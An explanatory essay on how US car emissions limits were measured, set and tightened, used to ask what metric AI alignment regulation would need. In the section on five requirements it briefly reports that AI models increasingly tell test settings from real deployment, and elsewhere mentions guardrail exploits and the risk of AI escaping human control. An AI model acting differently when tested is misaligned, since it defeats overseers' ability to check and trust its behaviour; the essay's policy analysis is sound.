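# Measurable limits in car emissions regulation and the missing metric for AI alignment

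## What a technology-forcing standard needs from its metric

Vehicle emissions standards are legal limits on the pollutants a car may emit. In the United States, regulators set exhaust limits in grams per mile, and a manufacturer must show that a car model meets them before selling it. AI alignment is how closely an AI model's behaviour follows the intentions and limits set by its developers and users, including in untested situations. Governments have begun to regulate the most capable AI models, and proposals for stricter rules often borrow from older industries that have numerical limits. Alignment has no measure equivalent to grams per mile, and whether it could have one depends on what a regulator needs the measure to do.

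Car emissions law requires unusually much from its metric because it has often been technology-forcing. A technology-forcing standard sets a legal limit that existing technology cannot meet and a deadline by which industry must develop the means to meet it. The usual example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, in which Congress ordered a 90% cut in the main exhaust pollutants of new cars by the middle of the decade. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Milestones* page gives the limit for hydrocarbons as 0.41 grams per mile. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), it was not clear in 1970 how anyone would achieve this cut. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate sponsor, accepted that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

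The older legal view was the opposite. In the 1950s Los Angeles County wanted to require emissions-control devices on cars, but its own lawyers advised that the requirement would be void until somebody had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on the market. A rule requiring an existing device needs very little measurement, because an inspector can open the bonnet and see whether the device is there. If the device does not exist yet, the regulator has to rely on measured emissions.

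A technology-forcing standard has to include a way to measure what it limits. The historian Lee Vinsel calls these rules performance standards because they specify both a criterion and a testing protocol, according to Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016). Congress seems to have recognized this need in 1970, when it gave the regulator 180 days to issue the measurement techniques along with the limits.

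### Design standards, performance standards and management-based rules

A performance standard is one of three basic ways to write a safety rule. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Firms plan, then act, then produce outputs, which include harms to other people as well as goods for sale.

Under a design standard, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation, the regulator intervenes at the acting stage, for example by telling a chicken-packing plant which chilling equipment to install. Under a performance standard, the regulator intervenes at the output stage by setting the highest bacterial count that packed chicken may carry, and leaves the method to the plant. Under a management-based rule, the regulator intervenes at the planning stage. The plant must work out where contamination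 could enter, write a plan to control it, keep records and correct what goes wrong, but the regulator doesn't set the result in advance.

On Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, which of these is workable depends on how similar the firms are, both to each other and over time, and on how much it costs the government to measure the output or a close proxy. If the firms all use similar and stable methods, the regulator can find a good technique once and prescribe it to everybody. If measurement is cheap, a performance standard is viable and will generally achieve the goal at lower cost than a design standard, because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. Carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure because a regulator can calculate them from the fuel that a plant burns, without a detector in the chimney.

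When an industry is varied and fast-changing and its harms are hard to measure, prescribing a technique works badly and so does prescribing a result, which leaves a strong case for a management-based rule. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at carcasses and smelling them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is of little use against microbes. The US Department of Agriculture moved toward such rules in 1996, when it began to require each plant to identify its "critical control points", the steps at which it can remove or reduce a hazard, and to set a limit for each. Chemical plants came under similar duties after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide facility in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people.

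A management-based rule can therefore produce plenty of numbers, but it matters who picks them. The meat plant chooses its own critical limits, and the regulator checks that it has chosen some and keeps to them. Some rules require less. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for cutting their use, but does not make them carry the plans out. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that if the regulator cannot get firms to take the public goal seriously in their planning, the firms will probably not follow costly plans in ways that serve that goal.

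A regulator can use a performance standard to force new technology, for example by requiring pollution to fall to a tenth of today's level within five years. Management-based rules can require better plans, more records and more frequent audits, and may well make plants safer, but they give the regulator no measured outcome to tighten in this way.

Frontier AI closely resembles the awkward case, because methods change from one model to the next and the harms that worry people most are hard to measure. As one would expect, the rules so far lean towards management. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated their own plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, and notes that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn such practices into law.

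### What there is to measure in an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that takes inputs and generates outputs, and developers usually create it by having it learn from data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so regulators have a less stable definition to work with than they do for cars. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for size or training computation, and lets the boundary shift with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model.

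A model's capabilities are the tasks it can complete, and its propensities are how often it tends to do something, given that it can. A locksmith can open your front door, for example, but is unlikely to do it uninvited. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that the two were largely unrelated, so greater capability did not make a model safer under pressure. But they can interact, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates: a system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate may be less persuasive than its skills would suggest.

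Alignment is mostly a matter of propensities, which are harder to measure than capabilities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, measures one dangerous capability with a virology test, on which the model scored 23.8%, give or take 6.2 points, and human experts score 22.0%. For propensities, the same report warns that realistic benchmarks (standardised tests) are difficult to build. Capability researchers also have a formal model that relates a system's ability to the difficulty of a task, much as examiners do with pupils and questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues that propensity research has had no equivalent, and that most of its indicators only count instances of a bias or tendency. The paper proposes a model that may fill this gap.

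Researchers have not even settled on a definition of "alignment". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It adds that current work tends to emphasise behaviour, and that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. The difference matters to a regulator because people can observe a model's behaviour, at least in samples, but have no agreed way to observe its goals or values.

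A safeguard is a measure that a developer adds to keep a model from causing harm or helping a user cause it, such as training it to refuse certain requests, a filter on its answers, or a monitor that can halt a task. Safeguards differ from alignment, since a filter can block a dangerous answer that the model was willing to give. They can also fail independently of alignment. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in production.

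### Affirmative safety and the missing denominator

Affirmative safety is the closest proposal to an emissions limit for AI. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, so regulators would no longer need to find evidence of danger before stepping in. The paper's illustrative thresholds for acceptable risk are 1 in 100,000 each for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

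These figures lack a denominator, though they resemble limits in grams per mile. The table gives no period and does not specify whether the risk belongs to one model, one company or the whole industry. A chance of 1 in 100,000 per model per day would add up to about 1 in 270 over a year, which is a very different policy from 1 in 100,000 over a model's lifetime. The precedents that the paper cites have denominators. US reactor designers must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, and the international standard for electronic safety systems uses failures per year. A footnote in the paper shows how easily such a number can go wrong without its definition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ceiling of 0.1% for deaths from reactor accidents means 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face, not a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident.

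A regulator could quickly supply the missing denominators, but measuring a given model against the threshold is much harder. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggested using evidence from a model's outputs, its internal workings and the way its developers trained it. They also wrote that current systems were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and that there were few formal guarantees for frontier systems. Two years later, Casper and Mindermann still judge that tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. An affirmative-safety threshold needs an upper bound on the worst a model could do, and they point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound.

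The thresholds in affirmative safety require a risk that somebody can measure. A safety argument may not need numbers, since courts convict people "beyond reasonable doubt" without computing a probability, and the electronics standard itself accepts qualitative estimates of hazards. I think affirmative safety can therefore still work as a principle about who carries the burden of proof. But if officials decide case by case whether the evidence is good enough, a strict official may end up banning everything, a lenient one may end up collecting paperwork, and neither can tell a company how far it is from passing.

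### Five requirements for the metric

What would a measure need before a regulator could hang a falling legal limit on it? The discussion so far points to five things.

1. A defined quantity. The regulator has to name what the test counts, in what unit, and per what. "No loud music after ten" starts an argument between neighbours, while a limit in decibels at the bedroom window can end one. The sample thresholds for affirmative safety fall short here, though better drafting would fix that.

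2. A procedure that gives the same answer in different hands. A kilogram of flour weighs a kilogram on the grocer's scales and again in the customer's kitchen. Technology forcing makes this more pressing than it is for ordinary rules, because engineers have to test prototypes for years before the deadline. If the regulator's laboratory then gets a different figure, they have spent those years aiming at the wrong target. With AI systems, Casper and Mindermann warn, results may depend substantially on the tools and memory a model has and on how the evaluators set up the test.

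3. A known link to harm. Police officers test drivers' breath for alcohol because alcohol in the blood goes with crashes. They could test for garlic just as precisely. Coglianese and Lazer's condition that a proxy be well correlated with the output is this same requirement, and the link also has to survive companies' efforts to improve their scores. The chemistry that ties fuel to carbon dioxide stays put however badly a firm wants a lower figure. AI developers can game a benchmark, which raises its score and leaves the model's behaviour elsewhere as it was.

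4. A check in ordinary use. A restaurant kitchen is at its cleanest on the morning of an inspection that the owner knew about, which is why hygiene inspectors turn up unannounced. US regulators likewise test cars that drivers have already put miles on, as well as the prototypes that manufacturers submit. For AI the need is at least as great, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world deployment.

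5. A scale with room to tighten. A radar gun that cannot read below 50 kilometres an hour is no help outside a school where the limit is 30. The cut that Congress ordered in 1970 made sense only if instruments could register a tenth of what cars were then emitting, and if a tenth of the grams really meant a tenth of the pollutant. A bare pass or fail has no such range, and neither does a test on which every new model already gets full marks.

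A measure that misses one of these requirements can still be useful. A regulator may use a rough score to decide which company to visit first, or which model to examine more closely before release. But all five requirements seem necessary when a limit is meant to make an industry achieve something it does not yet know how to do. Does any safety property of an AI model meet all five?

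## How a car's exhaust becomes a number in grams per mile

For cars, grams per mile comes close to meeting all five requirements. The figure comes from a laboratory test, the Federal Test Procedure (FTP), which both the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and manufacturers run. The test combines chemical analysis with an agreed description of an ordinary drive. Engineers and officials took almost twenty years to develop both, from the large traffic surveys of the mid-1950s to the version introduced with 1975 models.

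### From a cold engine to three bags

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the laboratory begins the test by taking the car for a preparatory drive and then leaving it standing for 12 to 36 hours at 20 to 30 °C. This wait, called a soak, lets the engine get cold. A cold engine needs more fuel because fuel vaporises badly in it. The catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust chemically, does very little until it reaches about 600 °F (315 °C). EPA's *Federal Test Procedure Review Project* (1993) put emission rates during a cold start at 20 to 100 times those of a warm engine running normally. Cars of that time produced most of their emissions in the first tenth of the test.

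The car then goes onto a dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under its wheels while the car stays in place. Technicians set the rollers to reproduce the drag from air and tyres at each speed, as well as the car's inertia, since a heavy car takes more work to speed up than a light one. They set the weight in steps, so any car with a test weight of 3,438 to 3,562 pounds runs as a 3,500-pound car. The settings simulate a smooth, level, dry road with little or no wind.

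Sampling begins when the engine starts. The driver follows a driving cycle, a fixed second-by-second speed schedule, putting the car in gear 15 seconds after the start and pulling away 5 seconds later. *Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule* (Kruse and Huls, 1973) describes 18 stretches of driving, separated by stops of up to 39 seconds, that cover 7.46 miles in 1,372 seconds. The driver then switches off the engine, waits about ten minutes, restarts it warm and repeats the first 505 seconds. Including the repeat, the test covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour, with a top speed of 56.7, according to DieselNet's reference page *FTP-75*.

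During the test, the laboratory fills three bags with exhaust samples. The first covers the opening 505 seconds, while the engine warms up. The second covers the rest of the trip, and the third covers the repeat.

### From a concentration to a mass

Gas analysers measure concentration, such as the share of the gas in a bag that is carbon monoxide. To convert that share into grams, the laboratory also has to know the total amount of gas. This is difficult to measure because the flow from a tailpipe rises and falls as the driver uses the accelerator.

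Engineers got round the problem with a constant volume sampler. A pump draws a steady flow of gas through a duct, always more than the engine produces, and clean air makes up the difference. When the driver accelerates, more exhaust and less air enter the duct, but the total stays the same. A thin side line carries a small, fixed fraction of the mixture into the bag. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Emission Regulations for 1977 and Later Model Year New Light-Duty Vehicles*, set two conditions for this method to give the true mass: the laboratory must measure the total volume of the mixture, and the sample must stay in proportion to it throughout. In one common design, the laboratory gets the total volume by counting the turns of a calibrated pump. The rest is multiplication:

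mass = concentration in the bag × total volume of diluted gas × density of the pollutant

Suppose the pump moves 10 cubic metres a minute, or about 84 cubic metres over 505 seconds. If the first bag contains 41 parts per million of hydrocarbons, counted by carbon atoms, then about 3.5 litres of hydrocarbon vapour went through the duct. The vapour weighs roughly 0.58 grams a litre, so the car emitted 2.0 grams.

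The air used for dilution contains traces of the same pollutants, so the laboratory also analyses a sample of that air and corrects for them. To measure hydrocarbons, an analyser burns the sample in a hydrogen flame and measures the electric current that the burning carbon produces. Other instruments measure how much infrared light the carbon monoxide absorbs and how much light the nitric oxide gives off when it reacts with ozone. The gases don't keep indefinitely in a bag, and in the cold-weather version of the test the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows 20 minutes from the end of sampling to get a stable reading of the exhaust.

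### From three bags to one number

The laboratory now has three masses and, from the rollers, three distances. It combines them for each pollutant with this formula:

grams per mile = 0.43 × (m1 + m2)/(d1 + d2) + 0.57 × (m3 + m2)/(d3 + d2)

Here m1, m2 and m3 are the grams the car emitted while the first, second and third bags were filling, and d1, d2 and d3 are the miles it covered in those periods. The first fraction is the emissions per mile for a 7.5-mile trip that starts with a cold engine, and the second is the emissions per mile for the same trip starting with a hot engine. The second bag appears in both fractions because a warmed-up car should behave the same way however the trip began, so that part needs to be driven only once. The weights 0.43 and 0.57 represent the shares of trips that start cold and hot.

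A car might emit 2.0, 0.3 and 0.5 grams of hydrocarbons over the three parts of the test, which are 3.59, 3.86 and 3.59 miles long. The cold trip combines the first two parts, for 2.3 grams over 7.45 miles, or 0.31 grams per mile. The hot trip combines the last two, for 0.8 grams over the same distance, or 0.11 grams per mile. The weighted average is 0.43 × 0.31 + 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.19 grams per mile, well under the 1970 limit of 0.41.

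### Why grams replaced parts per million

The first limits were set as concentrations instead of grams per mile. In 1959 California's health department recommended that a car's exhaust contain no more than 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5% carbon monoxide. According to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's timeline of early emissions law, the baseline for these limits came from a survey in which engineers measured 293 cars on paved sections of the Los Angeles River. Officials estimated from the survey that a car with no controls emitted 1,375 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 3.8% carbon monoxide, so the limits meant cuts of 80% and 60%.

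Concentration is simple to measure, but smog depends on the amount of pollutant in the air. If two cars' exhaust contains 275 parts per million of a pollutant and one car puts out twice as much exhaust, that car emits twice as much of the pollutant. Diluting the exhaust with extra air pumped into the pipe also lowers the measured concentration without removing any pollutant, unless the tester corrects for the added air. Several manufacturers' control systems for 1966 pumped in air, though they did so to burn off the pollutants.

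California's test accounted for exhaust volume only on average. In its later form, the driver repeated a short pattern of seven modes, such as idling, cruising and accelerating, seven times from a cold start. Testers multiplied the pollutant concentration in each mode by a factor that reflected how common the mode was in traffic and how much exhaust it typically produced. One acceleration from 15 miles per hour made up 45.5% of the total weight. The factors were the same for every car, so the test made no allowance for differences in exhaust volume, especially between heavy and light cars. According to a review by BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, this was one reason researchers looked for a new cycle.

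The first federal limits, for 1968 models, accounted for the difference only roughly, allowing 410 parts per million of hydrocarbons from the smallest engines they covered, 350 from the next group and 275 from engines above 140 cubic inches. In June 1968 the federal government rewrote the passenger-car limits as masses, allowing 2.2 grams per mile of hydrocarbons and 23 of carbon monoxide, starting with 1970 models. It did so before it had a good way to measure those masses, since the draft procedure for the constant volume sampler came out only in April 1969.

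### A commute in Los Angeles

To set a limit per mile, regulators also have to choose which miles to measure. In the mid-1960s, employees of California's Vehicle Pollution Laboratory drove to work in a 1964 Chevrolet fitted with instruments. By trial and error, the laboratory then found a 12-mile route on nearby streets, which it called LA4, that made the engine work in about the same way as the commutes had. According to BITRE, the laboratory wanted a route that would let engineers reproduce rush-hour driving at other times of day.

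Researchers first reduced the route to an artificial four-minute cycle of straight-line accelerations and steady speeds. Federal engineers replaced this with a recording of a real drive. Six drivers took a 1969 Chevrolet round LA4, each in 35 to 40 minutes. According to EPA's review, the engineers discarded one of the six recordings because its driver had accelerated much harder than the others. The remaining five were surprisingly alike, and the engineers kept the one whose time was closest to the average.

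They then shortened the 12-mile recording while keeping its average speed about the same, because a 1969 study had estimated the average trip in Los Angeles at 7.5 miles. The cuts removed much of the freeway driving, so they also took out slow, congested stretches to compensate. They capped acceleration at 3.3 miles per hour per second because the belt-driven rollers of the day could not handle more. The result became the official cycle for 1972 models and still forms the core of the FTP.

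EPA later described the correlation between emissions on the edited drive and on the whole route as very high. BITRE reports correlations of 0.99 for carbon dioxide, 0.94 for carbon monoxide and 0.77 for hydrocarbons, but these come from only five vehicles, and the hydrocarbon figure is respectable at best. There was no figure for nitrogen oxides. BITRE expected that it would have been worse, because those emissions are sensitive to acceleration, which the engineers had just capped.

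The 1972 test used one cold start and one bag. A survey of driving in five cities then found that the average car made 4.7 starts a day, many of them with a warm engine. Scientists had also come to think that emissions later in the day contributed to smog, as well as those from the morning rush. Regulators therefore added the ten-minute stop, the hot restart and the weighting formula for 1975 models. If two of those 4.7 starts are cold, the cold share is 43%, which matches the formula's weight for the cold start.

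### The same car under different procedures

The 1975 change gave the same car a different number. The table compares the results of three ways of counting, in grams per mile. It uses the hydrocarbon example above and the figures for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides from the worked example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003).

| Way of counting | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
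|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only, as in the 1972 test | 0.31 | 3.98 | 0.355 |
| Weighted cold and hot starts, as in the 1975 test | 0.19 | 2.54 | 0.354 |
| Hot start only | 0.11 | 1.47 | 0.353 |

The choice of test procedure hardly affects this car's result for nitrogen oxides, because it emits almost as much of them on a hot start as on a cold one. For carbon monoxide, the car meets the 1970 Act's limit, which EPA's *Milestones* gives as 3.4 grams per mile, on the 1975 procedure but would fail on the 1972 procedure. A figure in grams per mile is therefore incomplete without the procedure used to measure it, and a regulator who changes the procedure but keeps the same limit tightens or loosens the law.

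Other countries used different driving cycles. By BITRE's account, the European test of the 1970s had the driver repeat a stylised pattern four times over 4.1 kilometres. One Japanese test began with a warm engine and never went above 40 kilometres an hour, to imitate traffic in Tokyo. Fuel consumption also depends on the cycle, but *Automobile Fuel Economy on Fixed Urban Driving Schedules* explains the differences between several city cycles with a simple model based on average speed. It should therefore be possible to convert fuel results roughly from one city cycle to another. Cold starts make this harder for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide.

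### Getting the same answer twice

An analyser produces an electrical signal, which laboratories must match to a concentration. They do this with calibration gases, supplied in cylinders, that contain a known concentration of the pollutant. A technician first feeds the analyser a gas with none of the pollutant and sets the reading to zero, then feeds it several known concentrations and plots the response. Suppliers compare their cylinders with reference gases from a national standards laboratory, so analysers in different cities are ultimately calibrated to the same standard.

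A laboratory can also test the whole measurement chain at once by releasing a weighed amount of propane into the sampler and comparing that weight with the one calculated from the pump and analyser readings. The closest equivalent in alignment testing would be a model in which researchers have planted a flaw, but a planted flaw may not resemble one that arises on its own.

Calibration reduces error from the instruments, but the car and its surroundings can vary too. According to EPA, certification and enforcement tests take place in a laboratory so that they are repeatable. The rules fix the fuel, the soak, the temperature and the timing of each step, and according to eCFR they apply equally to tests by manufacturers and by the agency. An engineer with a prototype can therefore run the same test that will later decide whether the car goes on sale. A laboratory may use different equipment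 if it shows that the results are equivalent or better and gets approval in advance. It may also read the same bag several times and average the readings, but under the federal rule that CustomsMobile reprints, it may not report a result pooled from several tests, so it can't average a bad run with better ones.

The test still allows some variation, and keeping it consistent over the decades has taken steady maintenance. Drivers never follow the speed schedule perfectly, so the rules set tolerances. EPA noted in 1993 that the procedure did not specify an altitude, although thin air upsets the mixture of fuel and air in an engine that doesn't compensate for it. The agency was also replacing its small twin rollers, which used water brakes, with large single electric rollers that simulate a road better.

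### What happens after 50,000 miles

A car that is clean when new may not stay that way. California's first rules for control devices required them to work for at least 12,000 miles. In 1966 the state's pollution board tested 532 of that year's cars with exhaust controls, and more than half exceeded at least one emissions limit. Cars with higher mileage were more likely to fail, and Los Angeles County officials predicted that practically every car would fail by 50,000 miles. Manufacturers blamed poor maintenance. Some people had expected each car to comply, but the board's director replied to critics that the cars came very close to the standards on average.

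Federal standards later required cars to stay within the limit through 50,000 miles, and then through 100,000 as well. According to the National Academies, manufacturers set the emissions of new cars substantially below the limit to be sure of complying at the end. To account for ageing when testing a new car, the laboratory uses a deterioration factor, an estimate of how much emissions increase with mileage. J. J. Keller (2025) reprints a version of the rule in grams per kilometre, which requires applying the factor and rounding the result to the same number of decimal places as the standard before comparing the two.

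For the car in the example, a factor of 1.5 would turn 0.19 into 0.29 grams per mile, which still passes. A factor above about 2.1 would put it over the 0.41 limit. Whether a new car passes therefore depends partly on a forecast, which regulators have to check later against cars that people drive.

### The gram and the typical trip

The mass of hydrocarbons leaving a tailpipe is a physical fact. If two laboratories disagree about it, at least one is wrong, and they can look for a leak or a bad cylinder of gas. Laboratory checks can't settle whether a 7.5-mile drive across Los Angeles in a 1969 Chevrolet is a typical trip. Surveys can help, but someone still has to decide whose driving counts, in which city and at what time of day.

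The choice of driving cycle also depended on theories about smog. California's original cycle represented an average over 24 hours. Its successor represented the morning rush, and the 1975 change added back some driving from the rest of the day. Each of these reasonable steps changed which cars looked clean.

By the early 1990s, the basic test cycle no longer matched how people drove. In 1990 Congress told EPA to make its tests reflect current driving, and the agency put recorders in 113 cars in Baltimore for seven to ten days each. Drivers there averaged 24.5 miles per hour, compared with 19.6 on the cycle. About 18% of their driving time involved combinations of speed and acceleration that the cycle did not contain. Their trips averaged 4.9 miles, which was shorter than the cycle.

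The Baltimore data also undercut the 43% weight, but they conflict on whether it is too high or too low. Fewer than a quarter of starts involved a cold engine, which suggests that the test was too harsh. But catalysts cool much faster than engines, and only about 30% of starts had one hot enough to work immediately, while the test assumes 57%. Using the same three bags from the example car, a cold share of 25% lowers its figure from 0.19 to 0.16 grams per mile, while counting every start without a hot catalyst as cold raises it to about 0.25. The 0.25 figure is surely too high, since many of those engines were still warm.

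Developers and regulators could agree on a representative mix of tasks for AI models, much as engineers agreed on a commute for cars, and update it when usage changed. For cars, though, the agreement only had to cover which trips to drive and how to weight the results, because everyone involved already accepted what a gram of carbon monoxide was and how to measure one.

EPA doubted that any test could copy real driving in full, and didn't think one had to. It would add a missing kind of driving to the test cycle only if that driving contributed significantly to emissions and if adding it would lead manufacturers to build cars that were cleaner on the road. EPA mainly suspected hard acceleration, because engines under heavy load often burn extra fuel to protect the catalyst, which can raise hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide almost as much as a cold start does. EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions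 to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996) kept the Los Angeles commute and added supplemental tests for aggressive driving.

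## How emissions limits were set, checked on the road and tightened

The laboratory procedure gave regulators a quantity to limit, and the size of the limit depended on how polluted the air was in American cities. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the trade association for makers of emission controls, Congress estimated how far car emissions had to fall before the air would be healthy. The federal health department had already estimated the necessary cuts at 92.5% for carbon monoxide, 93.6% for nitrogen oxides and 99% for hydrocarbons. Such estimates assumed that the concentration of a pollutant was roughly proportional to the amount emitted. If the worst air in a city holds ten times the safe concentration of a pollutant, and the pollutant comes from cars, then cars must emit a tenth as much, or even less if traffic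 is growing.

The department had prepared its figures for a 1969 agreement with the carmakers, which aimed at healthy air by 1990. Congress did not want to wait that long and settled on 90% cuts in all three pollutants, with deadlines of 1975 and 1976.

### How 90% became 0.41 grams per mile

Congress set the percentage cuts for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide relative to what the law allowed 1970 models to emit. Nitrogen oxides had no federal limit yet, so the starting point for that cut was the average that engineers measured on 1971 cars without nitrogen oxide controls, according to EPA's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (1971). In June 1971 EPA converted the cuts for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into limits of 0.41 and 3.4 grams per mile. The limit for nitrogen oxides became 0.4 grams per mile.

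EPA set the first two figures at a tenth of what a car built to the 1970 limits would emit on the test procedure for 1975 models. The 1970 limits were 2.2 and 23 grams per mile on the old seven-mode test. EPA's numbers imply that the same car would register about 4.1 and 34 on the 1975 procedure. A 90% cut from the 1970 limits themselves would have given 0.22 and 2.3. If EPA had changed the test but kept those starting figures, it would have nearly halved the hydrocarbon limit without anyone voting to do so.

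The limits for 1974 models also exist in two versions. A court opinion of February 1973 gives them as 3.4 grams per mile of hydrocarbons and 39 of carbon monoxide. Two months later an EPA decision, printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), gives 3.0 and 28, because the agency had restated them using the 1975 test procedure. The same decision lists emissions from a car without controls as 8.7 grams per mile of hydrocarbons and 87 of carbon monoxide. Compared with those levels, the 1975 limits were cuts of 95% and 96%.

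### A lawsuit about a forecast

Congress let carmakers ask EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if they had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was still not available. In the spring of 1972, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, Volvo and the truck maker International Harvester asked for a suspension. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, refused, and the four American companies sued. The ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) is the main legal test of the limits Congress set in 1970.

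The evidence covered about 500 test cars. Only one, a Chrysler, had met both limits, and no car had met them after the required 50,000 miles. EPA therefore had to predict emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor, as in certification.

That factor could decide whether a car passed. EPA arrived at an average hydrocarbon factor of 0.80 for Ford's cars, which meant that the cars would get cleaner as they aged. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. A car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass at 0.24 with EPA's factor but fail badly at 0.75 with the Academy's.

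EPA had no suitable General Motors car to test, because the company had concentrated on a different kind of catalyst. The agency took the untreated exhaust of a General Motors engine and calculated how a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would change it. For Chrysler, the agency left out some high readings that it blamed on malfunctions elsewhere in the car. The judges pointed out that cars on the road would malfunction too. They also noted that the Academy put a margin of error of 20% to 30% on the manufacturers' data, while EPA gave none for its own forecast.

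The court held that the companies had shown the technology was not available and that EPA had not shown that its forecast was reliable. It sent the case back to the agency and gave it 60 days to decide again.

So the case was about the forecast of whether cars that nobody had built yet would pass a known test. Testing the cars would settle that question within two or three years. The opinion records no challenge to grams per mile as a unit, to the test procedure or to the 4,000-mile starting point. Problems with measurement were secondary. Companies had run many of their tests on other procedures, and EPA admitted that it could not convert the results precisely. The two sides also disagreed about how many hours on a test bench equalled 4,000 miles of wear on a catalyst.

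The judges also worried about the effects of a technology-forcing deadline that wasn't credible. EPA could in theory shut down any carmaker that missed the 1975 limits, but the court thought it obvious that the agency never would, because about one American job in seven depended on cars. If General Motors failed to meet the limits, the government would probably relax them for everyone at the last minute. Ford, which seemed to be ahead, would by then have tooled up to build cars that cost more and drove worse than they needed to under the relaxed limits, and so would lose out for having taken the law most seriously. The court weighed this risk against the Academy's estimate that a year's delay would add little pollution, since 1974 models were already much cleaner than uncontrolled cars.

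In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set interim limits for 1975 models. In most of the country, cars could emit 1.5 grams per mile of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide, which he judged most models could meet without a catalyst. In California, which had about a tenth of national sales, the limits were 0.9 and 9.0, which he expected to require catalysts on every new car. The companies would then learn to mass-produce catalysts for California before they had to supply the whole country. He could design this compromise only because emissions were measured on a scale, which let him choose limits between the 1974 limit and the final one.

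### Late, and then steadily down

Catalytic converters arrived in 1975, but *Milestones* lists two further delays by Congress to the full limits. In 1974 Congress moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1978. In a 1975 White House letter, President Ford recommended that Congress keep the standards then in force through model year 1981. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981, and it relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. New cars met the amended limits in 1981, six years after the original deadline for the carbon monoxide cut. They used catalysts that treated all three pollutants and computers that adjusted the fuel mixture for the catalysts.

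Limits on nitrogen oxides were later tightened repeatedly. EPA's *The History of Reducing Tailpipe Emissions* (1999) gives the limits for cars up to 2009.

| Model years | Limit for cars, in grams per mile |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.1 |
| 1977 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 1.0 |
| 1994 (Tier 1) | 0.6 |
| 1999–2001 (voluntary agreement) | 0.3 |
| 2004–2009 (Tier 2) | 0.07, as a fleet average |
| 2025 onward (last step of Tier 3) | 0.03 for nitrogen oxides and organic gases together, as a fleet average |

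The limit fell from 3.1 to 0.07, a cut of 98%, on a test that still had the 1975 procedure at its core. The rows are not perfectly comparable. The Tier 1 limit of 0.6 applied up to 100,000 miles, but the limit over the first 50,000 was 0.4. Congress had originally demanded 0.4 for 1976, so that limit came into force 18 years late.

Tier 2 also changed the limit to an average of 0.07 grams per mile across a manufacturer's sales. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) lists eight permanent "bins", each with its own set of limits. A manufacturer could certify each model to any bin as long as its sales met the average. Five cars at 0.20, for example, needed thirteen at 0.02 to balance them. Averaging lets companies make cuts where they are cheapest, and it works only because grams from different cars can be added together.

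Tier 3 began with 2017 models, and its last step applies to model year 2026. Cars must now average no more than 0.03 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides and organic gases combined. That is about 80% below the 0.16 grams per mile allowed in the Tier 2 bin with a nitrogen oxide limit of 0.07 grams per mile. A rule EPA issued in 2024 halves the average to 0.015 grams per mile by model year 2032.

Tier 2 tightened the nitrogen oxide limit much more for diesel cars. According to EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*, Tier 1 allowed them 1.25 grams per mile, and a Volkswagen Jetta diesel had to certify at 0.07 grams per mile under Tier 2.

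### Driving that the cycle left out

All of these limits applied only to the driving covered by the test. An engineer whose car has to be clean up to 57 miles per hour has no legal reason to keep it clean at 75, and may have good reasons not to, such as protecting the catalyst. A car can therefore emit more on the road than in the laboratory even if no one intends to cheat.

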